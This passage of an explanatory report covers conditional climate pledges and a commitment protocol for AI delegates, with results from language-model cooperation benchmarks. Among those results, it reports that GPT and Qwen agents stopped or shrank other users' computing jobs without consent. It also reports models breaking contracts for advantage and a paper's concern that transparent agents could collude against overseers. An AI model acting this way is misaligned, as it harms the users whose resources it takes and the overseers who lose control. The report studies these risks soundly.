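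No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first US withdrawal. At the G20 summit in July 2017, the other 19 members declared the agreement irreversible. Canada, which had once tied its target to American law, kept its Paris target and later raised it. Trump cancelled $2 billion of the $3 billion that the United States had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries. In 2019, other donors pledged nearly $10 billion to the fund, and many doubled their earlier contributions.

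The second US withdrawal has not caused a collapse either. In 2025 the EU, China and Australia all announced targets for 2035, and the remaining donors stayed in South Africa's coal partnership. But new pledges of public climate finance fell steeply in 2026, so this time nobody has filled the funding gap. Nobody can know what targets China or the EU would have chosen if the United States had stayed.

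Hardly any conditional obligations existed, so the American departure released no other country from its commitments. The pledges' vagueness made them weak incentives, but it also made the agreement hard to destroy. The four conditional laws in the earlier example collapsed when one country repealed its own. If the agreement had worked that way, the threat of collapse would not have restrained Trump, who called climate change a hoax, and his withdrawal would have ended every other country's cuts too.

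A designer should therefore expect that some party will eventually leave whatever the penalty, and should write offers that shrink in proportion when it does. For parties that penalties can deter, the exit rules matter more than the size of the fine. Kyoto required only one year's notice for a five-year commitment, which let Canada wait until it knew it would miss its target. If notice took effect only after the current period had been settled, as the interstate voting compact requires around elections, a country could no longer escape what it owed for that period by leaving. A deposit that a country forfeits by leaving early could reinforce this rule. Based on Kent's estimate, keeping Canada in would have required a deposit of about C$14 billion, and a government asked for that much at the start might never have joined.

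## Building a conditional-pledge protocol for AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates and acts for a person or organisation, its principal. Delegates that share a computing pool or an energy supply can free ride on each other, as countries do. But they can publish their pledges as code, and a computer they all trust can work out the result and often enforce it. The protocol below combines the schedules, measurable triggers, deposits and exit rules from earlier sections.

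1. **The principal sets limits.** It signs a mandate that states what the delegate may pledge, how much, for how long and with how large a deposit.
2. **The delegate publishes an offer** in a standard format that gives the unit, the period, the condition and a ceiling. The offer may never promise less when others do more, and the delegate cannot withdraw it before the period ends.
3. **A shared program computes the obligations.** It finds the largest feasible profile, the highest set of contributions at which all the published conditions hold together. Anyone can run the program again to check the answer.
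4. **The delegates lock their deposits.** If one does not pay, the program removes its offer and repeats step 3. No obligation takes effect until every remaining delegate has paid.
5. **A meter records use.** At the end of the period, delegates that met their obligations get their deposits back, and the others lose theirs.
6. **Obligations adjust or lapse.** If a delegate drops out, the program recomputes what the rest owe, which may be nothing. Offers expire unless the delegates renew them.

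### Four users of a computing pool

Delegates A, B, C and D each use 35 units of a computing pool that slows down when total use exceeds 100. Suppose a unit is worth 1 to the principal that uses it, and each unit of total use above 100 causes delays that lower every principal's payoff by 0.5. If one delegate alone cuts a unit, its principal loses 1 and gains back only 0.5, so no delegate cuts. Total use is 140, and each principal gets 35 − 0.5 × 40 = 15. If each delegate cut 10 units, each principal would get 25.

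Each delegate offers to cut its use by a fraction of the others' total cut, up to 10 units. Suppose there are four delegates and the fraction is one third. The program starts with each delegate cutting 10 units. For each delegate, the others' cuts total 30 units, and a third of that is 10, so all four cuts stand.

Now suppose D's software crashes before it submits an offer, while its principal's jobs keep running at 35 units. For each of A, B and C, the others' cuts now total only 20 units. Each one's own cut falls to 6.7 units, then 4.4, then 3.0, and eventually zero, so the failure of one delegate ends the whole agreement.

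If the fraction is one half, A, B and C still owe cuts of 10 each, because half of 20 is 10. Total use is then 110, much better than 140. A fraction between one third and one half would not help, because the three cuts would still shrink to zero.

An offer that allows for a failure also leaves room for a free rider, as with the four countries' climate laws. The table includes a third offer with two steps. When all four take part, each principal gets 25 under every version.

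| Offer | Cut by A, B and C without D | Total use | Payoff of A, B and C, each | Payoff of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the others' cuts, up to 10 | 0 | 140 | 15 | 15 |
| One half of the others' cuts, up to 10 | 10 | 110 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 if the others cut 30, or 5 if they cut 10 | 5 | 125 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

With a fraction of one half, D gets 30 by staying out and 25 by joining, so it stays out. The two-step offer keeps half of each remaining cut and still gives D a reason to join, as would any fallback below 6.7 units in this example.

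Deposits allow a better solution. The delegates could apply a fraction of one half if the missing delegate has paid a deposit and one third if it never joined. If a delegate crashed after the deposits were in, total use would be 110, while a principal that stayed out would get only 15. A delegate that pretended to crash would gain 5, so the deposit must be worth more than 5. A delegate that really crashed would also lose its deposit, which is harsh but gives principals a reason to use reliable software.

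Some pools can cap each account at its agreed 25 units, which prevents a delegate from using more than it promised. The deposit still matters for pledges that the pool cannot enforce, such as a promise to help pay for new machines.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzes games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. In his example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open.

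Each programmer can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, both disks open. If only one does, its disk stays closed and the other programmer does worse than if both had submitted it. The matching pair is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither programmer gains by changing only their own program. Neither has to go first, because each program responds to the text of the other.

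Tennenholtz proves a similar result for any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one differs, the rest act to hold down the payoff of the player who submitted it. Heitzig and colleagues note that the equilibria of the schedules in step 3 can also be read as program equilibria in which every program represents a schedule.

Comparing program texts exactly is fragile, because one extra space in either file would turn cooperation into defection. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore study programs that run each other, so that programs that act alike get the same treatment.

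*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that looks for proofs and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Anyone who reads their code can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system able to prove that statement can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. No proof of cooperation exists for an opponent that defects, so nobody can exploit a FairBot.

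Reading code has been hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models do better. The best one tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) could tell in 88% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent, but a 12% error rate is still too high for a contract. The pool protocol avoids the problem by accepting only offers whose effect is obvious, such as those that state a fraction and a ceiling.

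### What readable code cannot prove

Writing pledges as code makes a treaty more precise. The EU's leaders could argue for years about what counted as a "comparable" effort, whereas a published schedule fixes the response to every possible set of cuts. Other delegates can also test the schedule on offers that nobody has made yet.

But the code does not show that anyone will carry out its instructions. Tennenholtz points out that the computer running the programs only determines which actions they select, and does not necessarily have the authority to execute them. In the pool, the program may calculate that A owes a cut of 10, but A's use falls only if A's principal or the pool's operator reduces it.

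The code also reveals little about the delegate that wrote it. Most delegates will be neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that another agent cannot usefully read these numbers, partly because different sets of them can produce the same behaviour. They add that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. A designer should therefore make the short published offer binding rather than rely on anyone's understanding of the delegate. The delegate can negotiate freely, but it cannot reinterpret the offer afterwards.

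Dafoe and colleagues list trusted hardware among the tools that could make commitments credible. A suitable chip can sign a record of which program it has loaded, so other delegates can verify that the published code is the code running. The signature does not show that the meter is accurate or that the principal has no second account.

Most agents will know each other only partly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that more transparency supported more cooperation in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The paper treats this as a risk because AI agents could also collude against their overseers.

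### Sharing something that cannot be divided

Delegates can easily divide a cut in use among themselves, but they may also compete for a machine that only one of them can use properly. Suppose there are two delegates. If only one claims the machine, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they interfere with each other and receive 2 each. If neither claims it, both get 0.

If each delegate claims the machine with the same probability *p*, independently of the other, each can expect

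payoff = 10*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*²

The highest value is 3.125, at *p* = 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the machine would give each delegate 5 on average, but both would have to trust the coin.

Kalai and colleagues show how the players can run a fair lottery themselves. Each player's delegate submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, A gets the machine, and otherwise B does. If either delegate picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, each player has an even chance of getting the machine, whatever the other delegate picks. Cryptography can keep the numbers sealed, so that neither delegate sees the other's number before choosing its own.

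Kalai and colleagues use such lotteries to prove their commitment folk theorem for two players. (Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results that many of them knew before anyone published a proof.) They show that a single set of commitment devices can support every outcome, or mixture of outcomes, that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Tennenholtz's original result covers only outcomes in which the players randomise independently, so in this game it reaches no higher than 3.125.

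A device in the model responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces, which avoids circular promises. Two delegates that each promise to do the opposite of what the other does may never settle on an action, but a delegate that responds to the text of an offer always can. The devices are also voluntary, since each player may still play the game without committing to anything.

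The theorem shows that commitments can achieve many outcomes, including very lopsided deals, but it doesn't predict which one players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They probably won't do so unless they talk first. A standard offer with equal terms could give delegates an obvious starting point.

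Delegates may also have private information, such as how urgent their principals' jobs are. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theory to this case by using programs that both act and reveal information conditionally.

### Why promises to pay can fail

Delegates could also pay each other to contribute, as in Varian's compensation mechanism. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that such offers can fail even when everyone knows all the payoffs and every promise is binding.

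In their example, two players, A and B, each decide whether to contribute one unit of a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| Who contributes | No payments | Each pays 2 if the other contributes | A changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only A | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
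| Only B | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without payments, neither contributes. If each promises to pay 2 for the other's contribution, contributing is never worse than refusing, and both can get 2.

But A can do better by withdrawing its promise and instead offering B 1.1 for every unit that *either* player contributes. A now loses by contributing, because it would have to pay B for its own unit too. B knows this and contributes alone, since 0.1 is better than nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. B can do the same to A, so the pair of promises that gave each player 2 does not last.

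Jackson and Wilkie give a simple test for two players. An outcome can last only if it gives each player at least its "solo payoff", roughly the most it could get if it alone could make offers. Here the solo payoffs are 3 each, or 6 in total, but the players have at most 4 to share, so no outcome passes. The two-country game with a choice between 0.3 and 0.6 passes the test, because each country's solo payoff is 0.748, which is what it gets when both choose 0.6.

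Matching schemes such as Guttman's avoid the trap by allowing only payments in proportion to what the other party contributes. A protocol for delegates could likewise reject every other kind of payment offer.

Good outcomes are easier to support with three or more players. A player can promise to pay each of the others a large sum if it misbehaves, which works like a deposit. With two players, the other can cancel this promise by offering to pay the money back. With three, a player that wanted to cancel it would have to refund twice what it received. The third player needs no other stake in the game, so an escrow account can fill the role. However, if all the players but one act together, they can still cancel the promise.

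### Small pledges in many rounds

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, propose a fix in which players promise payments in small, capped amounts over many rounds. Another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the promises made so far stand and the players choose their actions.

In one example, two players each choose an old system or a new one. If both keep the old system, each gets 0. If they choose differently, each gets −2. If both switch, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Switching together gives the highest total payoff, but player 2 is worse off than under the old system unless player 1 pays them at least 3 in compensation.

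If player 1 could make one unlimited promise, it would offer only about 1. Player 2 would then get about −2 from switching, which is no worse than staying on the old system alone. Both switching would become an equilibrium, and player 2 would be worse off than before.

Now suppose nobody may promise more than 1 per round. Player 1 promises 1 in each of six rounds, after which the payoffs from switching are 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early, player 2 keeps the old system, and both get 0. Player 2 can always keep the old system because a single promise of 1 is too small to make it a bad choice.

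Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for nearly all finite games. If the players start from an equilibrium that small changes in payoffs cannot destroy, then under a low enough cap they can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves everyone better off than at the start. The proof shows that such a path exists, but not that the players will find it. The number of rounds also grows as the cap shrinks.

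A simpler method is to let every player vote at the end on whether to cancel all the promises. Geffner and colleagues consider this mostly unrealistic, because it lets players cancel other people's binding contracts. A shared program could avoid this problem by treating every payment offer as provisional until all the delegates confirm the full set, but it could not stop two delegates from making a private deal outside the program.

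### How much carries over from states and laboratories

Some parts of the protocol have already worked with people or software, and others rest on proofs or analogies.

| Part of the protocol | Evidence | For AI delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Combining separate offers | People sustained high contributions, and simple learning agents achieved half of the possible gain | Partly demonstrated |
| Reading each other's programs | Proofs, and language models' predictions about short programs | Demonstrated for short programs, inferred for whole systems |
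| Deposits | Experiments with people, mostly successful when everyone had to join | Inferred |
| Small pledges over many rounds | Proof | Inferred |
| Checks on authority, identity and shared errors | Comparison with states and companies | Inferred |

AI delegates differ from states most clearly in speed. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force, while delegates could exchange offers and lock deposits within seconds. Dozens of rounds of small pledges are therefore practical for delegates, whereas governments that met once a year would need six years for the six rounds in the example. But when D crashes, the strict offers fall to zero so quickly that nobody can restart it in time. A ten-minute grace period, during which the old obligations stay in force, would prevent many needless collapses.

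Triggers can also be more exact, because metering computing use is easier than comparing national efforts. But the meter covers only one pool, so a delegate can meet its obligation by moving its jobs to another crowded pool, much as factories can move to countries without a carbon price.

Enforcement should be easier as well. Canada had put down no deposit that it could lose when it left the Kyoto Protocol, but a pool's operator can suspend an account, and courts can enforce contracts between companies. But an operator that charges by the unit earns more when total use is 140 than when it is 100, so somebody else should measure use and hold the deposits.

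### Who can bind the principal

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments may assume that another country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister can negotiate and sign for it. Most important treaties also need ratification at home. A company that receives an offer from an AI delegate has no rule as clear to rely on. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about a refund, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Because the case concerned wrong information, it does not settle whether a delegate can commit its principal to a year of reduced computing.

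The signed mandate in step 1 is meant to fill this gap. If A's mandate allows cuts of up to 10 units for one day, the program rejects an offer to cut 12 units or to cut for two days. Principals could require a person to approve anything beyond those limits, though this would slow the process somewhat.

A principal must also be able to dismiss a delegate that behaves badly, but it could use this power to escape a burdensome promise. Dismissal should therefore stop new offers at once but leave existing obligations in place until the period ends. The deposit helps enforce those obligations, because the principal has already handed over the money by the time it claims that its delegate malfunctioned.

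### One principal with several delegates

A company can start another delegate in a minute, whereas a government cannot easily create a second country to sign a treaty. Suppose A runs 25 of its 35 units under its own name and 10 under a new name, E. E joins the agreement with B, C and D, but A does not. All four members use the strict offer of one third.

E cuts its 10 units, so B, C and D cut 10 each. A then moves E's jobs back to its own account, which never joined. The meter correctly shows that E kept its promise, and E gets its deposit back. But A still uses 35 units, total use is 110, and A gets 30 instead of 25. The strict offer was supposed to prevent this kind of free riding.

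The remedy is to count principals rather than delegates. The pool could count all the accounts that one company pays for as one party. Companies can set up subsidiaries, so the rules would also have to cover common ownership. A second safeguard is to make each pledge conditional on total use. If B, C and D had promised to cut only while total use stayed at or below 100, A's trick would have released them from their pledges. However, any newcomer would also have released them, even one unrelated to A.

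Hidden duplicates also weaken the other protections. A rule that four of five delegates must join gives little protection if one company controls three of them. The same company could also cancel promises in the way Jackson and Wilkie describe for groups of all the players but one.

### Errors that every delegate shares

AI delegates may all run on the same model and misread an offer in the same way, whereas governments have separate civil services that tend to make different mistakes. This difference affects how useful the tolerant offer is.

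Suppose each of the four delegates has a 5% chance of failing in a given period.

| | Strict offer (one third) works | Tolerant offer (one half) works |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates fail independently | 81% | 99% |
| All four fail together | 95% | 95% |

If failures are independent, the chance that at least three delegates cut their use rises from 81% to 99% when the protocol tolerates one failure. If all four delegates fail together, tolerating one failure doesn't raise that chance and still invites free riding. A designer should therefore find out which models the delegates use before choosing the fraction.

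A mistake in the shared program would give every delegate the wrong obligation at once. To catch such mistakes, two teams could write the program separately and run both versions on the same offers. If the results differ, the previous period's obligations could stay in force until a person finds the mistake.

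## Testing whether AI agents cooperate under such protocols

Nobody seems to have tested a whole protocol like this one, but researchers have tested several of its parts on language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. Usually the models play small games for points, with and without a way to make binding promises.

### Four games and six models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons step by step before answering. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

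One of the four games is a public goods game in which three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally, so a player gets back only half of what it contributes. The other three games, each with two players, are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds) and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named more pays $2 to the other. Both would do well by naming $5, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so two selfish players end up naming $2.

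In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no promises | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round; players also see how partners' earlier partners behaved | 0.23 | (not calculated) |
| Reputation, short record | New partners each round; players see only their partners' own recent rounds | 0.32 | (not calculated) |
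| Repetition | Same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A program plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the longer form of reputation can all support full cooperation among selfish players, so differences in cooperation between these mechanisms must come from how well the models used them. The models used reputation badly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. With models like these, a public list of kept promises would be a poor substitute for binding promises.

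### Why mediation is closest to a conditional pledge

A mediator publishes in advance how it will act for the players who delegate to it, depending on who else delegates. In the public goods game, a good plan is to contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise to keep the points of those who did. This amounts to each player promising "I will contribute if both of you do", with a participation threshold of three.

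If the other two players have delegated, a player gets 1.5 by delegating too and only 1 by keeping its point, because the mediator then keeps the others' points as well. If either of the others has not delegated, delegating and keeping its point give the player the same amount. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by keeping its point. A threshold of two would work less well. If only two players delegated, they would get 1 each, no more than if nobody contributed, while the third would get 2 by keeping its point.

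A contract changes the payoffs instead. A player gains 0.5 by keeping its point, so a contract with a penalty of more than 0.5 for keeping it makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do. The contract results are therefore better evidence for the protocol's deposits than for its conditional offers.

| Model | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
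| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A model can score above 1 under contracts by collecting payments from other players. Claude was sometimes too generous. Mediation has the lower average mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

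The models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one and voted for every proposal they found acceptable, and the proposal with the most votes took effect. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Mediators were harder to design. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposals made it a Nash equilibrium for everybody to delegate, but the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Voting made up for many bad designs, since a group needs only one good proposal.

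The last column of the first table comes from a simulation that starts with equal numbers of each model and increases the share of those that earn more points, as if users were switching to them. Without a mechanism, this removes the cooperative models. With mediation or contracts, it removes the models that fail to use them, and cooperation becomes nearly complete. That is encouraging, but the simulation only changes the proportions of the same six models, and a developer could train a new one to exploit the others.

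### Contracts in code and in plain language

Most of these games end after one move, but in many deals between delegates, one side would have to act first and trust the other to follow. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model try to cross a small board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, but one player has only red chips for these squares and the other only blue. A player that finishes gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

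Players can promise to pay for each other's moves and then break the promise. The table shows the results without contracts.

| Model | Promises broken | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% |

The middle column includes promises that a player could not keep because it had run out of chips, so it overstates deliberate cheating. Broken promises do not fully explain the failures, because Llama 4 Scout broke more than twice as many as GPT-4.1 but its games went better.

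In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. In one version, a separate model turned the contract into a short structured record, and a program then made the payments. In another, the contract was the players' conversation, and the separate model reread it at every move to decide whether the contract covered that move.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the plain-language one. Wyse and colleagues found that the separate model judged very accurately, so misreading probably did not cause the plain-language contract's low rate. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to make further deals. Players with a plain-language contract seem to have treated this loose agreement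 as if it settled everything. They proposed only half as many further deals as players with a coded contract, and when they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the coded one.

This supports the protocol's use of a standard format for offers, as does *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026). It found that language models tend to leave out contingencies, which a conditional pledge needs, even though plain language lets them include as many as they like. The models also broke contracts when doing so was to their advantage. Forbidding this, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, made it less common, but often with a substantial loss of value.

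When only one player could finish alone, the coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player therefore had little reason to sign, like the country that gained nothing from the uniform rule in the earlier variant of the two-country game. Contracts that shared out the points for finishing could have rewarded the stronger player for helping, but in 39% of the unequal games only one player received any of the other's points. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%.

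These results come from a single game per board for every model except GPT-4.1, and each model negotiated only with a copy of itself.

### Fifteen agents and a funding threshold

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests larger groups. In one simulation, 15 copies of a model are offered an assurance contract with a participation threshold. Each decides whether to back a project that needs 14 pledges within nine rounds. If the project launches, backers get 1.15 for every 1 pledged; otherwise they get a refund. Money earns 3% a round in the bank but nothing while pledged, so each copy has an incentive to wait until the others have pledged.

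One of the other two simulations has 15 depositors who can withdraw their money from a bank, and the other has eight lenders who can refuse to renew their loans to a borrower. If too many do so, the bank or borrower fails.

The researchers then added three ways to commit. The bank, borrower or project founder could pay agents to commit or ask them to sign an unpaid agreement, and agents could also form their own coalition. The simulation enforced all three, but agents could leave an unpaid agreement or a coalition after giving notice. Seven models each played every version five times, and the table shows how many of the 35 runs of each version succeeded.

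| Way to commit | Project launched | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 8 | 6 |
| Paid commitment | 34 | 19 | 18 |
| Unpaid agreement | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| Coalition | 30 | 26 | 20 |

Results differed greatly among the seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. Claude launched the project in every run where the founder could pay for commitments and in no others. The coalition saved Claude's bank in all five runs, but it saved GPT-5.6 Sol's only once and never saved GPT-5.6 Terra's. DeepSeek's bank survived every time, even without a way to commit.

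Runs with more early commitment succeeded more often. When more than 45% of the group committed within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when at most 10% did. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the second group includes every run in which agents had no way to commit. But in runs of the bank scenario where agents could commit, success still rose from 58% with the least early commitment to 91% with the most. Some models may be more inclined both to commit early and to stay, so this does not prove that early commitment causes success. It would still take little effort to show delegates how many others have already locked their deposits.

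The project tests whether agents trust each other to join, but not whether they free ride, because a backer that stays out gets no reward. Fu and colleagues also tried four of the models with a threshold of all 15. When agents had no way to commit, launches fell from 13 out of 20 to 10. But the reward was also smaller in those runs and the bank paid more interest, so the threshold may not have caused the drop.

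### The missing tests of thresholds and matching rates

No published experiment appears to have changed only the number of language model agents that must join an agreement, or to have let such agents set matching rates of the kind Guttman proposed.

A few studies come close to testing such protocols. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), each agent promises a level of methane cuts and requests a level in return. This pairing resembles an exchange rate, but the agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game in which contributions produce a benefit only once the total passes a hidden level, but the agents cannot communicate, so they can't make pledges.

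*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold for contributions rather than for membership. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions totaled less than 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below 50%, and by contributing exactly 120 when it is above 50%, for example with 20 from each player.

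The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed about 20 each at every risk level above zero, and four contributed even when there was no risk. When asked separately, several could identify the choice with the higher payoff, but they went on contributing the same amount. When the other five players were scripts that never contributed, so the group could not reach 120, every model still contributed at least some of the time.

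These models look far more generous than those in *CoopEval*, and the prompts probably explain much of the difference. In their standard prompt, Huynh and colleagues told the models that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. When they told each model that only its own cash mattered, most gave less in the games without risk. Whether a delegate cooperates may therefore depend as much on how its principal words the instructions as on the payoff from cooperating.

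That matters for conditional pledges, which work by making cooperation in each party's interest. A delegate that always gives its fair share would keep giving to a group of free riders, which would hurt its principal. It is also vulnerable to players that stop contributing in the last round. In groups that mixed two models, one such player often caused the whole group to miss the target, though groups that had contributed more than they needed could absorb the loss.

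### Agents trained to make commitments

Another approach is to train agents to use commitments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees everyone's proposals and then accepts or rejects the whole set. Each proposal is a conditional pledge with a threshold of 100%, so it becomes binding only if every agent accepts. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

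In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation almost every time, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. The method also worked in public goods games with two, three, five and ten agents. With ten, an agent got back only 0.15 of each unit it contributed, yet the agents accepted more than 99% of the joint proposals.

The learning agents in RICE-N, the climate simulation, did much worse, perhaps partly because each treated the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. The newer method lets an agent account for its proposal's effect on the others' willingness to commit. In the public goods games, the training also penalised proposals that would leave somebody worse off, which helped the agents find good deals. Most principals will use a ready-made language model and could not retrain it in this way.

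### One agent for each person, or one for everybody

Delegates also have to notice each other's offers and respond in time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings. It used Qwen3.8-max, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though not every setting used all five models. The figures below cover three of the settings and are percentages of the best achievable result. The separate agents could send each other messages.

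| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The shared agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

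Many separate agents did nothing. As the number of teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs where this happened, but the users whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

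The personal assistants often acted too early. The special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. In reruns of the failed cases, Opus 5 agents honoured the request 46% of the time with no changes and 73% of the time under a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

These agents had no way to make binding pledges, so the results show which problems a protocol must solve, but not whether it would solve them. A shared program that collects every offer before it computes anything would prevent agents from acting too early, but it would not help with agents that never make an offer. For those, the signed mandate could include a default offer for the program to use.

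If the principals all trust one agent, the simplest solution is to have it act for all of them, without pledges. Competing companies may not accept a shared agent, since it has to decide whose job matters more. Separate agents also did well with better instructions. At the clinic, clear rules about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's result from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

### What the tests leave out

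The *CoopEval* games have two or three players, and CT-Bench has two. The financial simulations have up to 15 agents, but in each run they are all copies of one model, which probably makes it easier for them to predict each other. The clinic had up to 52 agents but no binding commitments. A test with a dozen delegates running different models would be much closer to a real computing pool.

Every game kept a perfect record of who had contributed. Suppose instead that a meter wrongly marks 2% of paid pledges as unpaid. With 15 parties, an agreement that needs all of them to pay would fail 26% of the time even if everyone paid, while one that needs only 14 would fail less than 4% of the time. Nobody has tested whether language models would forgive such errors or treat them as cheating.

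In the tests of binding commitments, the game enforced the terms. Under the coded contracts in CT-Bench, a player that had too few chips to make a promised payment scored zero for the whole game. A delegate in a real agreement would instead risk losing a deposit or being sued, and its principal might decide that breaking the promise was worth that risk.

The models played for points, with no real stakes. A company that stood to lose money would test its delegate beforehand, rewrite its instructions and look for loopholes in other companies' offers. *CoopEval* imitates some of this pressure by having better-scoring models become more common, but this only selects among existing models.

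Each agent kept the same goal throughout the tests. Agents could leave some of the financial commitments, but no test included a principal who changed their mind by cancelling a mandate halfway through or replacing a delegate to escape a promise.

Models newer than these already exist, and it is hard to predict how they would do. GPT-4o was the oldest model in *CoopEval* and used the mechanisms worst, which suggests that newer models use them better. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far newer, still failed in most of the bank runs even when it could form a coalition.

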